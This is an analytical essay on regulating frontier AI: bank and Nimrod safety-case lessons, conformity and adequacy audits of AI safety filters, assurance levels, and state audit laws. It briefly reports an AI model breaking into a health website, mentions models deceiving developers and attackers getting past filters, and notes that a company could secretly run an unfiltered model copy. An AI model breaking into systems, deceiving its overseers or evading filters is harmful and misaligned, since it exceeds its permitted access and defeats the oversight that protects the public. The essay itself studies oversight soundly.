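Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued for simpler rules in a 2012 speech called "The dog and the frisbee", which he wrote with Vasileios Madouros. The main Basel agreements had by then grown from 30 pages to more than 600. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing physics by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane thought regulators should also use simple rules when they cannot know the probabilities they face. A complex model needs a lot of data and can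 fit random features of past data so closely that it predicts the future badly. Complex rules also encourage people to focus on compliance instead of managing the risk.

Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 large banks as of the end of 2006, just before the financial crisis. A simple ratio of capital to total assets was better than the risk-weighted ratio at predicting which banks would fail. Haldane wanted regulators to give the simple ratio more weight and to employ fewer but more experienced supervisors, so his proposal relied on judgement as well as simple rules.

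The test covers only one crisis, and it may make the simple ratio look better than it is. Many countries did not yet enforce such a ratio, so many banks had little reason to manipulate it. It might predict failures less well once every bank had to meet it. A simple ratio used alone would also repeat the flaw in Basel I, because a bank could take on riskier loans without needing more capital.

#### A floor under the models

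In 2017, the international committee that writes the Basel rules agreed on a compromise. Banks may still use their own models, but their total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. The table shows how this works for an invented bank whose only assets are €1 billion in company loans with a standard weight of 100%.

| How the bank calculates its risk | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
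|---|---|---|
| Standard weight of 100% | €80 million | €80 million |
| Its own honest model, which gives a weight of 60% | €48 million | €58 million |
| Its own optimistic model, which gives a weight of 50% | €40 million | €58 million |

The floor eliminates the €8 million the bank would otherwise save by being optimistic, because both models give a result below the minimum. But an honest bank with safe loans has to hold €10 million more than its risk justifies. Some temptation also remains, since a bank whose honest weight is 90% can still save money by reporting 75%.

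Anthropic's promise to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3 works a little like this floor, although Anthropic set it for itself. The bank study is strong evidence that people understate risk when a lower estimate saves them money, even under supervision, and AI developers have a similar incentive. But the 22–29% figure can't be used to correct an AI developer's risk estimate. A bank's lower estimate automatically reduced its required capital, while under many AI policies executives decide what follows from an estimate. The researchers could also check which borrowers defaulted across thousands of loans. There will be no such record of AI catastrophes, so a similar bias could go unnoticed for much longer. A regulator could partly copy the study's method by asking someone with no stake in a model's launch to estimate its risk too.

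### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire extinguisher. The design flaw was decades old, and nobody had fixed it despite fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

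The aircraft also had a recent safety case, which concluded that it was safe. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the case, with QinetiQ, another defence company, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, examined it for the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that proper care in preparing the case would have prevented the loss. Instead, the case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved treated the work as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe anyway.

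*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes what went wrong in more detail. The safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks it listed, including the one that destroyed XV230, had not been closed or properly reduced. It did not address the lack of fire suppression where fuel lines ran close to hot pipes.

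Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The documents described the aircraft as originally designed and didn't account for decades of wear. Auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process, and few checked whether the argument was sound. Once finished, the documents went unused. An earlier inquiry into a fatal rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard much the same criticisms of railway safety cases, so the problem went beyond one careless team.

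Despite all this, he recommended keeping safety cases. He considered them invaluable when people use them to think about what could go wrong, and he wanted the military to write short ones itself, with a large role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because an author who sets out to show that a machine is safe tends to find that it is. University of York researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly had similarly suggested that a case should argue that the risks are under control and point out where they are not. Anthropic's risk reports are closer to this than conventional safety cases are.

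According to DE&S, the British defence procurement organisation, the Review also led to the creation of an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Improving the documents alone would have left the same people responsible for both preparing and accepting them.

A fixed rule requiring a fire suppression system in every compartment with fuel lines near hot pipes might have saved XV230, because an inspector could have found the problem without reading the safety case. But someone would have had to think of that rule first, and the engineers who designed and modified the aircraft over 30 years had not thought of it.

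Haddon-Cave's advice to write safety cases in-house is harder to apply to AI. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case knew too little about how the aircraft flew and aged. A frontier developer's staff know the model best, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Moving the work to outside consultants could reduce this conflict of interest but repeat the Nimrod mistake. His warning against assuming that a system is safe because of its record applies to AI more easily. Thirty years of flights did not show that the Nimrod was safe, and six months on sale without a disaster is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

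### What the National Academies concluded about comparing rules

The passwords, pipelines and laboratories count against fixed rules, and the banks and the Nimrod count against risk-adaptive ones, although Basel I's fixed weights had a problem too. The five cases should not be counted equally, because their evidence varies in strength. The evidence on pipelines and laboratories is mostly expert judgement, while the strongest numbers come from the password and bank studies. Only the bank study directly compares the same kind of decision under two systems.

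The five cases can show how each kind of rule goes wrong but not how often, because rules that fail or that agencies replace attract more studies and inquiries than rules that work. Suppose a country has 1,000 fixed rules, of which 30 fail badly, and 100 adaptive ones, of which 20 fail badly. A collection of the failures would include more fixed rules than adaptive ones, even though an adaptive rule would be more than six times as likely to fail badly.

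A committee of the US National Academies looked for better evidence in its 2018 study of industries where accidents are rare but very serious. Coglianese, who served on the committee, reported that it found little systematic evidence on the advantages of the different regulatory designs. The committee heard from regulators, companies and labour representatives. It also compared US pipeline regulation with Canada's, and US offshore oil regulation with the North Sea's.

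The usual labels also did not accurately describe what regulators did. The North Sea and American systems differed in emphasis but had a similar density of rules, and regulators in all the case studies used every type in the grid of rule designs, including prescriptive ones. North Sea regulators worked more closely with industry, but the committee could not tell whether management-based rules need such cooperation to succeed.

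The committee concluded that people rely too much on general lists of the advantages and disadvantages of each type of rule. How well a rule works depends on its details, the problem, the companies and the regulator's ability to enforce it. For example, a performance rule that makes the company prove compliance can differ greatly from one that makes the regulator prove a violation. The committee thought management-based rules could be useful where risks are complex and differ from site to site, and it suggested that regulators consider combining different types of rules.

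A regulator may also combine fixed and risk-based rules unintentionally. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop of regulators and researchers. Some participants pointed out that a regulator can measure what comes out of a smokestack but has to predict the chance of a nuclear accident. To trust the predictions, the regulator may require companies to use particular modelling methods, which brings back many of the drawbacks of a prescriptive rule. An AI regulator that did this would have a risk-adaptive standard with a fixed way of measuring risk, and the required tests could become outdated just as a required filter can.

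## How auditors check each kind of standard

A regulator that requires a developer to run certain tests will want a conformity audit to confirm that the developer ran them. It may also want to know whether the results are good enough, which requires an adequacy audit. Auditors can do either kind of audit under a fixed standard or a risk-adaptive one.

| | Conformity audit | Adequacy audit |
|---|---|---|
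| **Fixed standard:** run a filter that passes a set test | Was the filter on, and did it pass? | Does the filter stop today's attackers? |
| **Risk-adaptive standard:** assess the risk and choose safeguards to match | Did the developer make the assessment and act on it? | Is the assessment right, and are the safeguards enough? |

A risk-adaptive standard doesn't guarantee that an audit will check adequacy. An auditor can confirm that a risk assessment exists, that the right executive signed it and that staff repeated it on time without learning whether its figures are reliable. Checking compliance requires checking adequacy only when the standard limits the risk itself. If a rule allows 0.02 successful attacks on hospitals a year, for example, nobody can tell whether the developer complied without estimating the number of attacks.

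### One filter, two audits

Suppose the regulator in the hospital example slightly tightens its old filter rule. Every request to the model must now pass through a filter, and each quarter the filter must block at least 90% of a standard set of 1,000 harmful prompts.

The conformity auditor asks for the filter's settings, the log of changes to it, the four quarterly test results and a random sample of 300 requests from the past year. All 300 have a record of the filter's result, so she can be 95% confident that the filter checked at least 99% of the year's requests. She reruns the standard prompts, and the filter blocks 940 of them. She writes that the developer complied with the rule, a conclusion she can reach without knowing anything about hacking.

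The adequacy auditor starts from the harm. He asks for the developer's threat model, the estimates behind it, its records of attempted misuse, and a list of every product and partner that gives access to the model. He also asks for a version with the filter turned off, to measure how much dangerous help the filter blocks. Then he hires people who know how attackers currently get past filters. They make 200 attempts, and the filter blocks 140.

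That is a block rate of 70%, or between 64% and 76% once he allows for chance. With the other figures in the hospital example unchanged, he estimates 0.18 successful attacks a year (range 0.14 to 0.22). The tolerance is 0.02, so he writes that the filter is inadequate.

Both auditors are right. The regulator collected the standard prompts two years ago, and attackers have since switched to other methods. If the developer trained its filter on prompts like those in the set, the score may even have risen while the protection got worse. The conformity audit passes a filter that fails to stop current attacks because the rule doesn't require the filter to stop them.

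The adequacy audit is harder to get right. If the second auditor had hired testers who knew only the old tricks, they would have measured a block rate of about 94%. He would then have reported 0.036 attacks a year, less than twice the tolerance, instead of nine times the tolerance.

An auditor also needs access to more than the main product. During the 11-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers, an auditor who sampled only ordinary customers' requests would have found the classifiers running and had no reason to look at the contractors' work, where the gap was.

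The auditor also needs a tolerance that someone else has already set. Without one, he can report 0.18 attacks a year but can't say whether that is too many. If the regulator had set a tolerance of 0.2, the same filter with the same test results would pass. An auditor who picks the tolerance himself is making a decision about public safety that he wasn't asked to make.

The filter test also doesn't measure how often an unblocked attempt succeeds. If that chance could be anywhere from 1% to 9%, a filter that blocks 70% of attempts fails at any value in that range, but one that blocks 97% could be well within the limit or far over it. Adequacy audits are probably much better at catching safeguards that fail badly than at settling close cases.

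### How much confidence an audit can give

An audit report that concludes "we found no serious problems" may be based on two weeks of reading documents or two years of work inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how thorough an audit was. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, and these organisations would get more work if companies and governments adopted the proposal. The paper is nonetheless quite critical of how evaluators work now.

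| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditors can examine | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system, with its filters on and off; selected internal documents; a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems and some of their inner workings; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Problems in anything they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
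| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuing oversight; several million dollars a year | All models in full, any decision or process, and internal messages about safety, with automatic monitoring for changes | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and checks on the computer chips themselves | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of yet |

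The cost estimates are loose, as the paper states, but $5 million a year would be only 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, the level at which most duties in the state laws begin.

In the hospital example, an AAL-1 team could measure the 70% block rate if its testers were good enough, but only for one product during those few weeks. An AAL-2 team would also rerun some of the developer's own tests, so it might discover that staff had picked prompts that made the filter look good. It would also check that the model it tested is the one customers use. An AAL-3 team would notice when an engineer loosened the filter in March. An AAL-4 team should be able to find a copy of the model that the company was secretly running without a filter.

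Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-1 already achievable and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among its first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. The two highest levels still need research, and the paper's most optimistic dates for them are early and late 2027.

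An assurance level measures how sure auditors are of their answer, whatever the question. They could establish with AAL-4 confidence that a filter was switched on all year, even if the filter was ineffective. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies' claims and compare the companies' practices with their own policies, applicable law and industry best practice. None of these necessarily determines how much risk is acceptable. If every other developer's filter blocks 70% of attempts, a filter that blocks 75% is the best in the industry, but it still allows 0.15 attacks on hospitals a year.

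#### What present practice lacks

The paper also surveys outside assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. A few had been able to read a model's reasoning or some internal documents, but hardly any could examine a model's inner workings. They mostly tested what models can do and, increasingly, how models tend to behave. They rarely assessed safeguards or how companies make safety decisions, so there was little outside evidence on what an adequacy audit would have to judge.

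Companies published little about outside evaluations. Some system cards (the documents that accompany a new model) mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and many didn't describe the evaluators' methods. Neither companies nor evaluators usually published a substantive threat model, so it is hard to know what a good result rules out. The contracts were confidential, and developers could strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what came out.

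Assessments also covered only a single point in time. A company can enable a new tool, relax a filter's threshold or replace a classifier without changing the model, and any of these can make an earlier finding misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and the conclusions to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as filter settings.

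### What the laws require

By November 2026, Illinois had made audits mandatory for frontier developers starting in 2028, and California had set rules for auditors but had not required anyone to hire one. Virginia had ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

| Measure | Must developers have an audit? | What the auditor judges | Main date |
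|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Conformity | 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Conformity | Ban on unregistered auditors from 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | No | Conformity, by auditors who must show that they can assess risk | Criteria for auditors due 1 May 2027 |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Yes, if they become law | Partly adequacy, depending on the standards the state writes | None yet |

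#### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The House had passed it by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Most of the law's other requirements resemble those in California and New York. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

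The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance". The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on safety frameworks and public reports, describes any important departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported its incidents on time.

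Developers write their own frameworks, so an audit can be only as demanding as the framework it checks. For example, an auditor would look for tests against current jailbreaks only if the developer had promised to run them.

The act does let auditors consider adequacy to some extent. A framework has to describe how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate and how it uses third parties to assess their effectiveness, so the auditor can at least check that these reviews took place. The same section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, much as California does. If a developer publicly claims that its filter against bioweapons requests stops nearly everyone, but its own recent tests show that 30% of attempts get through, a compliance audit should find the contradiction.

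Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, interprets the audit more broadly and expects it to involve "verifying the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures". An ambitious auditor might do that, and a developer might welcome it, but the act doesn't require it. The act gives auditors a right of access to "materials", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but doesn't mention running tests on a model or turning off its filters.

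Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. For example, it could plausibly cite public safety to remove a finding that a filter lets 30% of attempts through, because attackers would want that information. The copy sent to the state may have the same redactions.

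#### California

California's two laws regulate the auditors. AB 1405 sets up a public registry and, from 2029, bans anyone who isn't on it from selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit". SB 813 adds a higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations, which the state will designate for their skill in assessing risk. According to his office, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework. The enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit.

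Both laws define a covered audit as one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so these audits check conformity. Under AB 1405, the audit report must also describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. The auditor does not have to report whether those standards were good.

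SB 813 was more ambitious two months before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a version with a state commission that would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for "advanced safety". Under the advanced standards, auditors would have examined whether a company's measures were adequate against foreseeable risks and whether a system's level of risk was appropriate to its uses and to the harm it could do. That would have been a real adequacy audit, though a voluntary one, and the commission would have had to define "appropriate". The final law has neither the commission nor the advanced standards. It still requires the top tier of auditors to be good at assessing risk, but it doesn't specify what they should compare the risk with.

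The same committee document quotes a proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026, which comes closer to an adequacy audit than either state's law. Independent evaluators would read a developer's full risk report, examine its most capable models and question its staff. They would then publish a review saying how rigorous the report's analysis was, whether its redactions were justified, and whether they disagreed with its estimate of the overall risk. This wouldn't settle how much risk is too much, but readers could compare the company's estimate with a second one.

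On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. The state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to finish the main work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also asked a group of experts to consider stronger measures, such as compulsory outside verification of the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers must file.

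Under the experts' recommendations, released on 18 November, the state would write baseline safety standards that every AI company must follow, and independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and use (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If the baseline sets a limit on risk, auditors can measure safeguards against it to judge whether they are adequate. If it is another list of documents and procedures, California will get more thorough conformity audits.

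### How audits can add to drift

Auditors have limited time, and some things are much easier to document than others. A reviewer can read a change log in an hour and defend her findings, but finding out whether a skilled attacker could get past a filter takes weeks, and the answer is open to argument. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what matters most for the risk, often without meaning to. Before the Nimrod fire, auditors of British military safety cases also tended to check the process rather than the argument.

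An auditor may also look at the wrong part of the company. A developer with a well-guarded public product may have a research model with fewer restrictions, a special version for one customer, or badly protected weights. A favourable report on the public product is accurate, but customers and officials may assume it covers the whole company. This gives the company a reason to keep improving the part that auditors look at. Holden Karnofsky worried about a similar effect in Anthropic's security work, and a yearly audit could make it worse.

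A compliance audit can also discourage a developer from promising much. The Cooley analysis warns companies that an audit report may become a "roadmap" for regulators if it exposes gaps between written policy and actual practice. A company can close such a gap by improving its practice or weakening its policy, and weakening the policy is usually cheaper. Illinois requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework, which should deter some of this weakening. But a new developer can write a vague framework from the start and then have little trouble passing its audits.

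#### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois and California both let the company hire and pay its own auditor, as most companies do for financial audits, but forbid any payment that depends on the result. This stops a company from directly buying a favorable audit. The auditor still has a reason to be lenient, however, because the company decides whom to hire next year.

Suppose five firms are qualified to audit the hospital developer, and the evidence on "substantial" compliance is mixed enough that two of them would conclude the developer had not complied. A developer that knows the firms' reputations can hire one of the other three every year and never get a bad report, without anyone lying or taking a bribe. If the state instead assigned a firm at random each year, the developer would have a 40% chance of a bad report each year and a 78% chance of at least one within three years.

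Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This is one person's account and doesn't show that any report was too lenient, but people in his position rarely have a reason to exaggerate the pressure. It is probably worse in AI than in accounting, because there are so few frontier developers that losing one as a client could eliminate a large part of an auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge frauds, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few big clients.

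SB 813 may unintentionally add to the pressure. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a court may treat a proper audit of the developer as relevant, though not decisive. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits, which is presumably why the provision is there, but also a reason to want a report that will look good in court.

California also weakened AB 1405's limits on auditors going to work for the companies they audit. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer afterward therefore has a reason to avoid writing a harsh report.

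The November recommendations deal with part of this. California would license the verification organisations and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, as in the example of the five firms. This could be difficult because the state would need to know what each firm is qualified to assess, and a specialist in network security may be a poor judge of a biology filter. There are also so few qualified firms that the state may have only one or two to choose from.

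Brundage and colleagues would go further by requiring, at AAL-3, that someone other than the developer pay the auditors. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. This body could repeat part of an audit and compare the results. A fair comparison would be hard if the developer had changed a filter since the first audit, so the first team would need to keep a copy of the exact system it tested.

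### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the California order of the same month asked experts whether to require a similar arrangement, in which a state-designated verification organisation would work on site at each frontier developer and audit it regularly.

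The clearest benefit would be speed. If an engineer weakens a filter on a random day of the year, yearly auditors will find the change about six months later on average, if they find it at all. An evaluator who can see changes as they happen might raise the matter the same week, and could ask questions before a risky test instead of investigating afterwards. METR's account of the break-in at Hugging Face came out more than a month after the attack. An evaluator on site might have asked beforehand how OpenAI knew its agents were isolated, but might equally have accepted the same wrong assurance the staff did.

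The value of embedded evaluators depends largely on what they may examine and publish. If they had access to every model and decision, their work would be close to an AAL-3 audit. Working on site with access only to approved documents would amount to a continuous AAL-1 audit. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also find it harder to write an unwelcome report, especially if the company can end the arrangement. Anthropic's June proposal would let evaluators publish their concerns about a developer, apart from confidential details. Embedded evaluators would need at least that much freedom to be useful to anyone outside the company.

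No state law yet requires either company to keep its promise. Illinois will require a yearly audit but not a permanent presence. In California, the idea would need new legislation, which lawmakers can introduce from 7 December 2026.

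## Rules for updating mandated safeguards as threats change

An adequacy audit may show that a required filter no longer stops current attackers, but developers can still legally use it until someone changes the rule. If a risk doubles every *T* months and a regulator takes *L* months to review a rule and put a new version into effect, the risk can reach 2^(*L*/*T*) times its starting level in that time.

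If the risk doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold during an 18-month process and twofold during a four-month one. In the hospital example, a developer that starts exactly at the tolerance of 0.02 successful attacks a year would reach 0.04 by the end of the four-month process and 0.45, or about one attack every two years, by the end of the 18-month process.

| Time needed to change the rule | Risk doubles every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
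|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 12 months | 8× | 2.8× | 2× |
| 18 months | 23× | 4.8× | 2.8× |
| 36 months | 512× | 23× | 8× |

The doubling time is an assumption, because nobody has measured one for the risk of a catastrophe. AISI's figure of 4.7 months is the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, not for how often attacks succeed. An attempt's chance of success also can't keep doubling. If it starts at 3%, five doublings raise it to 96%, and after that the number of successful attacks can grow much further only if there are more attempts. The risk might also stay flat for a year and then jump when someone publishes a jailbreak. The formula is useful for comparing procedures under the same assumption, but it can't forecast how dangerous models will be in 18 months.

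The delay between a threat appearing and a safeguard being in place includes the time to notice the threat, decide on a response and build the safeguard. If a regulator reviews its rules every 12 months and gives developers six months to comply, a threat that appears just after a review can go unaddressed for 18 months. Reviewing the rules every six months would cut this only to 12 months, because developers would still need the same time to build the safeguard.

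A regulator can prepare for the delay by requiring more protection than is needed at first. Anthropic's sixfold buffer of 2023 similarly allowed for growth between tests. A tenfold margin lasts about 13 months if the risk doubles every four months and 40 months if it doubles every year. Developers pay for the extra protection from the first day, whether or not the risk grows.

### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

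The simplest way to keep a rule current is to set a date for reviewing it. The review's effect depends on what the reviewer can do with the findings.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers. It can only make recommendations, so the definitions won't change unless the legislature passes a new law. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold itself by adopting a delegated act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. But the AI Act sets no deadline for using this power, so the Commission might not use it.

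Some American lawmakers want Congress to keep more control over updates. Under a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would prevent an official from extending the law to hundreds of companies alone, but it would also make every correction wait for Congress. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House committee approved 11 AI bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the package, called the process "frustratingly slow".

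An expiry date puts more pressure on lawmakers than a review, because the rule ends if they do nothing. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed one in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law. The whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would examine each part beforehand.

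The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. If Congress deadlocked in the ninth year of ARI's system, the federal safeguards would end even if the threat had grown. A draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would instead put a three-year limit on its override of state laws about how developers build models, so a deadlock would return those powers to the states. Lawmakers who mainly fear too little protection would do better to put expiry dates on exemptions and overrides than on safeguards.

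Nine years is also far too long to go without updating the rules, since a risk that doubled every year would grow 512-fold in that time. ARI relies on more frequent, regular reviews to keep the rules current, but doesn't specify how often they should take place.

### Reviews that an event sets off

A law can also require a reassessment after specific events, such as a break-in, a worrying test result or a new jailbreak. The EU's Code of Practice works partly this way, since developers must update their reports when they have reason to think their earlier conclusions are wrong. The reassessment can then happen months before the next scheduled review. But the developer is usually the first to know about the event, and may be the only one.

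Late reporting can delay updates to safeguards. An OpenAI model broke into an Australian health website in June 2026, but the company did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). A delay of about three months would use up most of a four-month updating process before the regulator had started.

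A reporting deadline would help only if the law counts such a break-in as an incident. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers report critical incidents to a federal agency within 15 days. The definition covers theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody and involved no such deception would probably not qualify, so the proposal has much the same gap as California's law.

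A broader definition would create more work for the regulator. If developers reported 500 near misses a year and each took an examiner two weeks to investigate, the regulator would need about 22 full-time examiners, well over half of the EU's 36-person unit. The regulator could accept a short notice for every near miss and order a full reassessment only when a required safeguard had failed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer on carrying out SB 53, lists how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

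Besides using the developer's own reports, ARI would let whistleblowers prompt a special examination and require government examiners to report immediately any imminent, severe danger that neither the federal standards nor the developer's framework addressed. Senior officials could then order the developer to stop training or using a model, add a safeguard, or withdraw the model from the market. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

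An emergency order can stop one dangerous model, but it leaves the general rule unchanged, so another developer could make the same mistake the next month. ARI would therefore use examiners' findings when revising the standards. Emergency orders are also of little use in Karnofsky's grey zone, where a model may be dangerous but the evidence would not persuade a judge.

### A minimum that only moves up

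In the hospital example, the regulator could require every filter to block at least 90% of attempts, and require each developer to do more if its risk assessment calls for it. A developer with an honest estimate would install the 96.7% filter. A developer that understated its risk would still have to block 90%, just as the floor under banks' models limits what a bank can gain from optimistic risk estimates. An inspector could check the minimum with a standard test and leave the harder questions to an adequacy audit.

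This design gradually fails if the regulator never raises the minimum. Once attackers learn to get past a 90% filter, the developer's own assessment is again the only real protection. A demanding minimum can also discourage developers from exceeding it, because managers may ask why they should pay for more than the law requires.

ARI mainly proposes a minimum standard that the regulator would revise regularly, drawing on developers' published commitments, independent research, examination findings, and technical analysis by the US government's CAISI. Each new version would have to protect the public at least as well as the last, but the technical requirements could become lighter if better methods gave the same protection. For example, if a new way of training made a model unable to help with biological weapons, the regulator could stop requiring the filter without accepting more risk.

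To apply this rule, someone has to measure the protection before and after the change. A developer could argue that a cheaper measure was just as good as its expensive filter, and the regulator might struggle to refute this if the evidence were as weak as the evidence on novices in laboratories. A ban on removing any safeguard would be easier to enforce but would preserve useless ones indefinitely.

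ARI would also let the regulator raise the minimum when one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard. This could discourage developers from inventing one, because each success might become a permanent requirement. It could also encourage a developer to invent a safeguard that is cheap for itself but costly for its competitors. ARI does not estimate which effect would be larger, and nobody has tried such a rule on frontier developers.

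### Letting firms substitute another safeguard

Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require businesses that handle card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which is mostly a list of controls. Version 4.0, which the industry's standards council published in March 2022, added a "customized approach" that lets a firm replace a listed control with its own if it proves that the replacement achieves the same stated objective.

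The firm has to describe its control, analyse the risk, test the control and keep monitoring it. An outside assessor then designs tests for that control and decides whether it meets the objective. Some requirements don't let firms substitute their own controls. For example, a shop can't devise its own way to store a card's three-digit security code after a payment has gone through.

Forced password changes show why a firm might want this freedom. If a password is an account's only protection, the listed options in version 4.0 are to change it at least every 90 days or to continuously analyse the account's security and adjust access. The stated objective is to prevent a stolen password from working indefinitely if nobody notices the theft. A firm could propose a different control, such as checking passwords against lists of leaked ones and blocking unusual logins. This might achieve the objective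 better than a 90-day change, because the North Carolina researchers could often guess a new password from an old one.

An AI regulator could copy this by pairing its filter rule with an objective, such as preventing users from getting sustained help with biological weapons. A developer could keep the filter or show that checking the identity of everyone who used the model for advanced biology achieved the same objective. The assessor would then carry out an adequacy audit. If the developer chose and paid the assessor, it would have a reason to look for someone who accepted weak evidence.

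Allowing substitution doesn't force a firm to change its safeguards. A developer that kept the listed filter would still comply after attackers had learned to get past it, so the regulator would still have to update the list. The card industry updated its own standard rather slowly. Its council kept the previous version in force for two years after publishing version 4.0, and gave firms a third year, until March 2025, to meet many of the new requirements. That schedule may suit millions of shops, but a handful of frontier developers would probably need less time.

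### A regulator that describes the attacker

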